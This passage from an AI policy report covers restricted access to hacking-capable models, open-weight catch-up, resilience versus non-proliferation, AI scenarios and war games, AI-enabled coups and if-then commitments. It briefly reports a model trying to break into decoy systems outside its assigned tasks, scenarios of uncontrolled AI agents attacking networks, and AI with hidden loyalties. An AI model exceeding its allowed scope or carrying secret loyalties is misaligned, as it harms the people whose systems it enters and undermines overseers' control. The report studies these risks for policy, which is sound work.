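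OpenAI said less about who received Astra's full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, access for advanced cyber work would go first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of its security programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI wanted to see how the model performed with this group before widening access. It also has a commercial interest, since it regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue.

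Members of such programmes accept conditions. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which covered the earlier GPT-5.5, they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to others. A separate tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained to find flaws and confirm that an attacker could exploit them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

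Companies that could repair their own software benefited from the head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These are Anthropic's figures, and the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the company should release the details behind them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and was puzzled that almost nothing had been patched.

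His complaint applies mainly to open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to these maintainers, who had fixed 97 (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

By 2 November, Anthropic's scans had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which its public ledger marked 217 (0.57%) as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, calls this "a staggering failure", but most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet made public. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. Maintainers had received 5,083 reports, excluding duplicates and withdrawn ones, and had fixed 217 flaws,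 or 4.3%. That rate is still worse than in May, and only 15 of the fixes had come since 8 September.

The ledger probably misses some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Attackers are known to have used only two of them, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But there would also be few attacks if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so we can't tell from this number whether the warning was justified.

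Human review is now the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It launched a free scanner that sends results straight to maintainers, who must check them themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that outside testers found that 85 of 97 serious findings from 48 other projects met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and only one was invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, thought the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

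AI can also write patches. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that OpenAI had spent $1.2 million finding 948 potential issues in Linux and preparing patches for them, or about $1,270 per issue. That is cheap if the patches are good, but someone still has to check that each one doesn't break anything.

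### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a closed model does little to stop attackers once they can download an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which is often cheap. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were generally about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI compared two open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks and found a lag of four to seven months.

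Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. If open-weight developers caught up with Mythos Preview at these speeds, the project's first partners had until between early August and early November. The organisations that joined in June had two to five months.

In open-source software, even a defender who started on the first day would have run short of time. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is ready, so that users have time to update.

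| Task | Time needed | Possible in 4 months? | Possible in 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Fix a flaw just before the 90-day deadline, then give users 45 days to update | 4.5 months | No | Yes |
| Fix the 4,866 reported flaws still open in November, at the average pace since April | About 13 years | No | No |

The 13-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 to maintainers without checking them first, so many may need no repair. Still, repairs would have to be more than twenty times faster to finish in seven months.

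In the time available, a large company can fix its most important products, turn on stronger login checks and practise restoring its systems from backups. Replacing old control equipment in a water plant takes much longer, partly because the plant has to keep running. In biology, a government could buy masks or order DNA suppliers to check their customers within months if it already had the legal powers, but a universal flu vaccine would take years.

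The window could also close early if someone steals the model or another company releases a similar one without good safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. Some attackers will instead need longer than the lag suggests, because the best open-weight models require powerful hardware. But Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, says it often takes only a couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once took a world-class computing cluster.

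Toner calls the window an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the release of open models, and researchers by forecasting a dangerous ability before it arrives. If a test gave six months' warning and someone acted on it, a four-month lag would become ten months of preparation.

### Limiting the spread or building resilience

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting AI that could cause a catastrophe. Their non-proliferation strategy is to track advanced chips, protect model parameters from theft and require safeguards on models. The argument for it is that AI could soon make massive attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.

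Toner accepts nearly all of this but rejects the conclusion that governments should try to prevent access indefinitely. A given level of ability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year, so a government that wanted to contain it would have to watch more and more people. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

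Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue for resilience over non-proliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want governments to invest in the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Non-proliferation, they say, depends on a single chokepoint, which could fail if one discovery made training much cheaper. To keep non-proliferation working, a government would need to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license every release, which would give it lasting power over what people may research and publish.

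Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. For years, such programs have searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. The programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet first went through a bad period, when teenagers brought down major websites, and they expect AI to cause similar trouble.

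The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous models to gain time, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access may help in the short run. They differ from Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly about how long restrictions can last and what governments should do meanwhile. The case for resilience is weakest politically, because resilience needs money and effort from thousands of schools, hospitals and agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have done little about it. A supporter of non-proliferation can fairly reply that these defences protect no one until they are built.

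Which strategy is better depends on the harm:

- **Hacking** favours resilience in the long run, since defenders can use the same models and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Glasswing suggests that a short restriction is also worth having, at least for companies that can fix their own code. But some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, so a restriction that outlasts the window may hurt mainly the defenders.
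- **Fraud and propaganda** favour resilience more strongly. A fraudulent email can look just like marketing, so a filter on the model would block a lot of honest writing. Detecting AI-written text afterwards is difficult too, and an early OpenAI detector caught only 26% of it. Banks that delay suspicious payments can stop a fraud whoever wrote the email.
- **Fake sexual images** justify a ban on tools made for nothing else, because such tools have almost no legitimate use to lose. Open-weight image models are already in circulation, though, so platforms and courts still have to deal with the images.
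- **Biological weapons** give the best case for restriction. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, an attack could kill millions, and vaccines are slow to reach people. Resilience matters here as well. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a large fall in risk from strong safeguards on closed models combined with checks on orders of synthetic DNA. If open-weight models catch up, the checks on orders will still work.

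### Whether accident research also prevents misuse

Karnofsky hoped in 2016 that work on accidents would indirectly reduce misuse. This is plausible for misuse by customers. A developer that wants its model to refuse criminals has to make the model follow rules reliably in situations nobody foresaw, which is also what accident researchers want. When a user gets around a refusal, the model is doing something its developer didn't intend.

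OpenAI's work on Astra gives this some support. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company designed its additional safety measures to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused far more prohibited requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also stayed within its assigned tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. But OpenAI ran both kinds of test itself. It may also have trained for each behaviour separately, so comparing one pair of models can't show that one improvement caused the other.

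A model can also become more obedient without becoming harder to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. If a criminal got hold of an account and set the scope to a hospital's network, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would attack the hospital. Identity checks and monitoring are meant to prevent this, and OpenAI strengthened both for the release.

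The argument fails when the misuser is the developer or a government, because the safeguards described above don't constrain either of them. The developer writes the rules for refusals, reads the logs and chooses who gets full access. A government that controls the developer can have the model refuse dissidents and help the police.

Accident research could even make this kind of misuse easier. A ruler who can't trust an AI system to follow instructions has a reason not to put it in charge of surveillance or weapons, and more reliable systems would remove that reason. They would also reduce the ruler's dependence on people. A secret police force needs thousands of officers, some of whom may refuse an order or talk to a journalist, but a reliable AI system could do much of their work for a handful of loyal officials.

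This isn't a good reason to leave AI unreliable, since accidents could be catastrophic too. But technical work on obedience has to come with limits on the people the system obeys. Outsiders need to know who has access to the strongest models and what instructions those models follow, and courts or legislatures need the power to intervene. With Astra, the public knows that the US government received the full hacking abilities, but not which other organisations did.

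## Scenario analysis of transformative AI

Limiting a hacking model to approved users can keep it away from criminals, but it can also give those users power over everyone else. Which effect matters more depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI will improve and how soon other developers will catch up. Scenario analysis is a way to plan despite this uncertainty. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. People use it to test a plan, much as a family might imagine a house fire and remember that the bedroom window doesn't open.

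A forecast gives the probability that something specific will happen by a certain date, such as the 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. A scenario about the same epidemic might describe who made the virus, which ministry heard about it first, and why the masks were in the wrong warehouse. Every detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. If it has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the whole story is right is about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The scenario may still be worth writing, because officials who read it may realise that they have no trucks to move the masks, and they would need those trucks in many other epidemics too.

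### Building and using scenarios

Suppose a government is planning for AI that can break into well-defended networks. Its analysts start with the uncertainties that would change the government's decisions. They can ignore next year's chip prices if the plan would be the same either way. Hospitals will almost certainly still run some old software, so this belongs in every future. Two uncertainties with two possible values each produce four futures, but ten would produce 1,024, so the analysts have to choose only a few uncertainties. Each future also has to be coherent. A company can't stay five years ahead of everyone else if anyone can download a model as good as its best one.

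For each future, the analysts ask what the government, the AI companies and the other main actors should do. They call an action robust if it does fairly well in all the futures. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, a list of policy options for Europe, recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, because a government needs technical staff to carry out any of the other recommendations. That seems a good candidate for a robust action. But an action can look robust because the analysts left out the future in which it fails, so it helps to ask someone who dislikes the plan to write one more scenario. And if one future is far more likely than the rest, a plan made for it may be better than a robust one.

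The analysts also list observations that would show which scenario is happening, such as open-weight models falling two years behind closed ones. Together, these steps closely match the three tasks that Karnofsky set for new institutions in 2016.

### AI 2027 and nearcasting

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a single story in detail. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and its co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland. In a post announcing it, the two said they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would resemble reality enough to help people prepare.

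In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-1, to speed up the company's AI research and stay ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company. The same training makes Agent-1 a good hacker, and its knowledge of biology could substantially help terrorists design weapons. OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating programming to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

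*AI 2027* shows how a company could create AI that helps with hacking and biological weapons while pursuing another goal. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, is trying to automate AI research, so a government that watched only for companies building hacking tools would miss it. A list of possible attacks would include both dangers, but not how they could arise.

In 2022, Karnofsky suggested a more limited exercise that he called nearcasting. It involves answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, for instance soon and with existing methods. He had found it hard to recommend actions because many that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another.

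Karnofsky's own nearcast features a fictional company, Magma, that has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within about a year. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will release a similar but less safe system first. Karnofsky asked how Magma could make the system safe, what it should use the system for, and when. He was mostly concerned with accidents, but the scenario also raises questions about misuse, such as whether Magma should let the government use the system during the delay.

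He favored this approach partly because people will have little time to react if transformative AI arrives soon, which makes it especially valuable to have thought about that case in advance. Repeating the exercise over the years would also show how its conclusions change, although he didn't consider this a "good" feedback loop. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

His assumption about Magma's lead already needs revision. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the leading American companies only zero to two months apart. With a lead that small, Magma could wait 6 to 24 months only if its rivals were about as cautious as it was.

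### MIRI's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses scenarios to organise research. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team sorts about 400 research questions under four ways that governments could respond to advanced AI:

- In **Light-Touch**, which resembles the present, governments interfere little with AI companies, and developers openly release very capable models.
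- In the **US National Project**, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
- In **Threat of Sabotage**, countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.
- In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them.

The team rated how much of each danger the scenarios involve:

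| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Lock-in means harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and the team openly favours a halt. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely would rank the scenarios differently.

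The research questions show what would have to be true for each scenario to work. Threat of Sabotage, for instance, needs security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model but still lets rival countries see each other's progress and interfere with it. Few levels of security would do both, and researchers can start checking now whether any real project is likely to achieve one. For the US National Project, one question is how the people running it could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

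MIRI's scenarios depend partly on what governments choose to do, but no single government controls the pace of AI progress. A government deciding whether to support an off switch therefore also needs to know how well the policy would work if, for example, a discovery let developers train models with far fewer chips.

### Role-playing exercises

In a role-playing exercise, people make decisions inside a scenario and respond to one another. RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises about AI crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of very advanced AI are too uncertain for the United States to rely mainly on laws made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, which officials can rehearse.

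Ten to sixteen people take part in each RAND game, often playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They hear about a crisis, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. The situation then changes in a second turn. Players need no preparation, so RAND can run the same scenario with many groups.

In the robot insurgency scenario, players face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learn about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Over four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. A real government might also have to respond before it knew whether it was dealing with misuse or an accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes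 each scenario in the series as both a crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. By that standard, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a small signpost of the kind in the robot insurgency scenario.

RAND's exercises on biological misuse involved more people, with 119 participants across ten sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes the results. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or transformed them, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or target particular threat actors. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That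 priority looks robust, since a government would want to detect an outbreak early whichever side was right.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The ministers also had no reliable way to check what the company told them about the model's risks.

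In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared. The ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company, and protecting the likely victims became more important. Participants wanted governments to review the weaknesses of critical infrastructure before a crisis, and to use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. They also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings.

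Some exercises look at competition instead of one government's response. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act out a race between the United States and China, and among developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. This format is useful for studying how one side's precautions affect the other's actions.

### An illustration with four futures

As an example of the method applied to a single measure, suppose a developer has a model that can break into most computer networks and lets only fifty approved organisations use this ability. AI progress could be fast or slow, and the ability could stay with a few developers or spread to many, including developers of open-weight models. The scores below are invented and range from plus three, if the restriction prevents a great deal of harm, to minus three, if it adds a great deal.

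| Future | Harm from small groups | Abuse of power by the holders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, few developers | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Fast progress, few developers | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Slow progress, many developers | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fast progress, many developers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When few developers have a capability, restricting access to it works well against criminals, who can't easily get it elsewhere, but it also gives those who have it an advantage over everyone else. If progress is slow, courts and legislatures have time to notice an abuse and respond, but if it is fast, the holders may be far ahead before anyone outside understands what they can do.

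The restriction does little when many developers have the ability. Defenders may get a year to repair their software if progress is slow, but if it is fast, criminals can download an equivalent model within months, before most repairs are finished.

The table leaves out defenders who don't get access. In 2026, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview excluded much of Europe. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* observes that companies can cite European regulation to justify this, and Washington can cite national security. Subtracting a point for excluded defenders would change the measure's rating to harmful in the fast future with many developers.

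The developer could improve the measure by approving more organisations, in several countries, and letting independent auditors see how they use the model. Suppose this raises the abuse scores from −1 to 0 and from −3 to −1 in the two futures where few developers have the ability. More users also mean more accounts to steal, so protection from small groups falls from +3 to +2 in both. Their totals become +2 and +1, and the totals for the other two futures stay the same. On these scores, the revised measure is at least as good in every future and better in the most dangerous one. Someone who thinks powerful users would ignore the auditors should keep the −3, in which case the revision lowers the total for that future.

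The two uncertainties also affect each other. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks only about two to three times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean tasks 16 to 128 times as long. A future with many developers could then become almost as dangerous as one with few, because being a few months ahead would give a company an enormous advantage. The signposts should therefore include how much more the leading models can do, as well as the lag in months.

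### Limiting spread and concentrating power

The abuse scores in the illustration reflect a danger that researchers have begun to study in detail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It argues that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to seize power with such AI, and that this could happen even in established democracies.

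They identify three things that would increase the risk. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities needed for a coup. A list of approved users mainly affects exclusive access, and it helps only partly because exclusive access can arise inside a leading project as well as between projects. For example, if only three executives at a company can use its newest model, giving more customers access to an older one does little to help.

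MIRI's table shows the same conflict. Moving from Light-Touch to the US National Project lowers misuse from high to low but raises lock-in from medium to high. MIRI counts authoritarian rule under lock-in, but misuse in Karnofsky and Dewey's sense also includes a government deliberately abusing its AI. In that broader sense, the national project wouldn't necessarily reduce misuse, because it would shift the means of misuse from terrorists to officials.

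How to weigh these risks depends partly on whether people could recover. After a terrorist attack that killed a great many people, society might still be able to rebuild and improve its defences, but by definition it could not recover from a dictatorship that could never be overthrown. This is a reason to take even a modest increase in the risk of lock-in seriously, though a large, well-supported reduction in the risk of an epidemic could still outweigh a small, speculative reduction in the risk of permanent tyranny.

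Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Of these recommendations, sharing conflicts most with limiting the spread of advanced systems. If each approved organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after it expanded.

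But it matters who the additional users are. A hundred more software companies would add many accounts to protect and do little to restrain a president. A court's technical advisers, an opposition-led legislative committee and an independent auditor would add only a few accounts and would have both a reason and some power to object. A developer worried about both dangers should therefore start with users like these when it widens access.

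### How AI 2027 has fared

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its own scenario by estimating how fast reality had moved relative to each quantitative prediction. The average across categories was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate the result. Later estimates in 2026 were higher, at 75% and then 70 to 90%.

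The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The group considered the prediction about biological weapons on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their warning levels for their models' abilities in biology.

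The grade can also be used to roughly correct the story's dates. The story has programming fully automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arriving about 33 months after. Dividing both by the grade, 0.65, gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the period between the two events from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group's fuller calculation puts this period somewhat later because the group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

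This sort of grading is a useful check on whether measurable trends are moving at about the speed described, and few other strategic analyses of AI offer one. For comparison, participants in a separate forecasting survey also expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. On these two measures at least, presenting predictions as a dramatic story doesn't seem to have made them less accurate than the survey's.

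The grade is much weaker evidence about the central claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will speed up AI research until progress becomes explosive, because this speedup is one of the hardest predictions to measure. In the scenario, AI makes the software side of this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When AI Futures Project graded itself, a randomised trial by METR had found that early-2025 AI tools made open-source programmers slower. However, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, although that implies a much smaller gain for research as a whole.

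People can also agree about test scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect scores to rise quickly but powerful AI to arrive late, because they think tests measure progress poorly. Better scores wouldn't change that person's mind. Some claims in the AI 2027 scenario can't be graded yet. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

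The group that wrote the scenario also graded its own predictions, some of which were loose enough to allow a generous mark. In the scenario, companies update their models frequently, and the group cited faster releases as evidence for this. Another reader gave the prediction only a B or B-minus, because the scenario did not define "frequently" and had led that reader to expect updates every day or week.

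An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, written in 2021, covers a longer period, describing how AI might develop over the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about the newer scenario, praises the 2021 scenario's accuracy but lists some errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022, well before the mid-2024 date he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. The propaganda error resembles one that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018. Two such errors don't establish a pattern, but analysts of political misuse should perhaps be slower to assume that people will use a persuasive tool effectively as soon as it exists.

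### Vivid stories and scripted exercises

Detailed scenarios can seem more probable than they are. "A rival steals the model, and America then bombs the rival's data centre" can't be more likely than "America bombs a rival's data centre", but it may seem so because the theft supplies a motive. Readers of *AI 2027* may also remember the year in the title better than the authors' uncertainty.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when each is unlikely. This is a good reason for analysts to write in detail, since missing practical steps and contradictions between assumptions are hard to spot in a vague story. However, a minister who reads only one detailed story may think it is more likely than it is. Authors could help by giving the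 probability of the main events alongside the narrative, or by writing a second story of equal quality with a different ending.

Role-playing exercises have a related problem, since players may discover only what the organisers put in. In the European exercise, an open-weight model took away the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer because the organisers wrote it that way, so the exercise is no evidence that such a model will appear. Similarly, officials who couldn't check a developer's claims naturally asked for experts who could. The organisers and funders may also share a view of which crises matter. RAND's supporters include Open Philanthropy and other donors concerned about AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

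Organisers can defend choosing the crisis themselves on the grounds that they are studying how officials respond to it. They can also run it many times. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's series and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Repetition reduces the influence of any one group of players, but not that of the script.

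The results are more informative when players given the same script disagree, as they did in the biological exercises about whether to restrict models or pursue attackers. Organisers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time. For example, half the groups could face FlowGPT with an open-weight rival from the start, and half without one. If both halves recommended the same measures, those measures would be better candidates for early investment.

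### Whether scenarios have changed decisions

Officials have taken part in scenario exercises beyond the German, Dutch and French sessions. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 that the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, helped to host. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. At the Munich Security Conference that year, senior leaders from several countries took part in an NTI exercise on the misuse of AI in biology.

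This shows interest, but attendance is weak evidence of influence. Officials may go because they already take the problem seriously, and what they ask for after a simulated crisis may be dropped in the next budget. No one seems to have publicly and convincingly traced a particular government decision about AI to a scenario. Even if a decision followed an exercise, its cause would be hard to establish. If Germany created a team next year to test AI models, the decision might have been prompted by the exercise or by the news that a model had taken over one of AISI's hardest practice networks.

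Scenarios have most clearly affected the people who write them. MIRI's team expected to choose its future projects from its own list of questions, and AI Futures Project uses its scenario to revise its forecasts. These decisions are much smaller than the ones scenarios are supposed to improve.

Better evidence wouldn't be very expensive to collect. Organisers could ask officials before an exercise what they planned to do over the next year, and check a year later what they had done. If more ministries wanted to take part than the organisers could handle, they could choose the participants by lot and give the others an ordinary briefing. With perhaps twenty ministries, such a study could detect only a large effect, but it would still be a better guide for officials deciding whether to spend an afternoon on an exercise than the number of people who had already played.

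## Warning signs and commitments made in advance

Officials who rehearse a crisis still have to decide when they would act in a real one. An if-then commitment makes that decision in advance. It is a promise or rule of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if those protections are not ready. Threat models suggest which capabilities matter, uplift experiments help to show whether a model has one, and research on safeguards shows which protections are possible. The capability works like a signpost in a scenario, except that people have already agreed how to respond to it.

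Karnofsky had asked for such warning signs in 2016. In 2023 he worked with METR on the first proposals for AI companies, and in 2024 he explained the idea in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Most of the primer is about one example involving chemical and biological weapons.

### Karnofsky's example, part by part

The example begins with a tripwire capability, a specified ability whose appearance in a model triggers measures agreed in advance. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests that this person could be someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A substantial chance might be anything over 10%.

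Ideally, researchers would give such people basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer lists substitutes, which become cheaper as they move away from the real question:

1. Participants attempt the hardest parts of the work with a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties.
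2. A human expert plays the part of a future AI and answers one group's messages while another group works alone. This doesn't test any model, but it shows where beginners need help and whether remote advice is enough to make the threat real. Researchers can also turn the conversations into quick tests, for example by showing a model a photo of a failing experiment and asking what went wrong.
3. The model answers questions about chemistry and biology.

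The question sets are informative mainly when a model fails them, and in 2024 developers could still rely on models failing. The 2025 laboratory trial was similar to the experiment with harmless germs.

Because tests are imperfect and models improve between them, Karnofsky wants developers to leave a safety margin by acting when a model seems to be approaching the tripwire. As a hypothetical tripwire, suppose a model becomes too dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, acting at 20 hours gives 4.7 months of warning, and acting at 10 hours gives 9.4. If it doubles every two months, those warnings shrink to two and four months.

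Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better training methods. The company dropped the figure in 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine the right margin with confidence.

Once a model reaches the tripwire in Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting dangerous advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it, because anyone who has the model's parameters can train its refusals away. A red team tests the protection against users by trying to extract the advice, and approves the release only if it can't.

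Karnofsky does not settle whether such a model could be released with open weights, though the same reasoning seems to rule it out. He leaves this undecided because open models have large benefits and because some risks may justify guarding a closed model but not banning open ones.

If the protections aren't ready, the developer should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Without this requirement, the commitment would only be a plan to improve security, which a company could fall behind on while its models kept improving.

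### Why people who disagree about timing can agree

People who expect the dangerous ability soon can support the commitment because it will bring strong protections soon, and those who think the ability is decades away or will never come can support it because it should require little more than regular testing.

Suppose that testing costs $1 million a year and the protections cost $50 million. Over five years, a person who thinks there is a 90% chance of reaching the tripwire expects the commitment to cost $50 million (0.9 × 50 + 5). A person who puts the chance at 2% expects it to cost $6 million. Both can sign the same document without agreeing about the future of AI. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, makes a similar case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He likes that the commitment replaces a dispute over intuitions about AI progress with a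 discussion of specific threats and how to test for them.

But this works only if people can tell whether a model has the ability. If the tests are inconclusive and the developer takes precautions anyway, the sceptic's company pays the $50 million even though he still thinks there is no danger. By 2025 the tests for biology had become inconclusive.

### The six tripwires of December 2024

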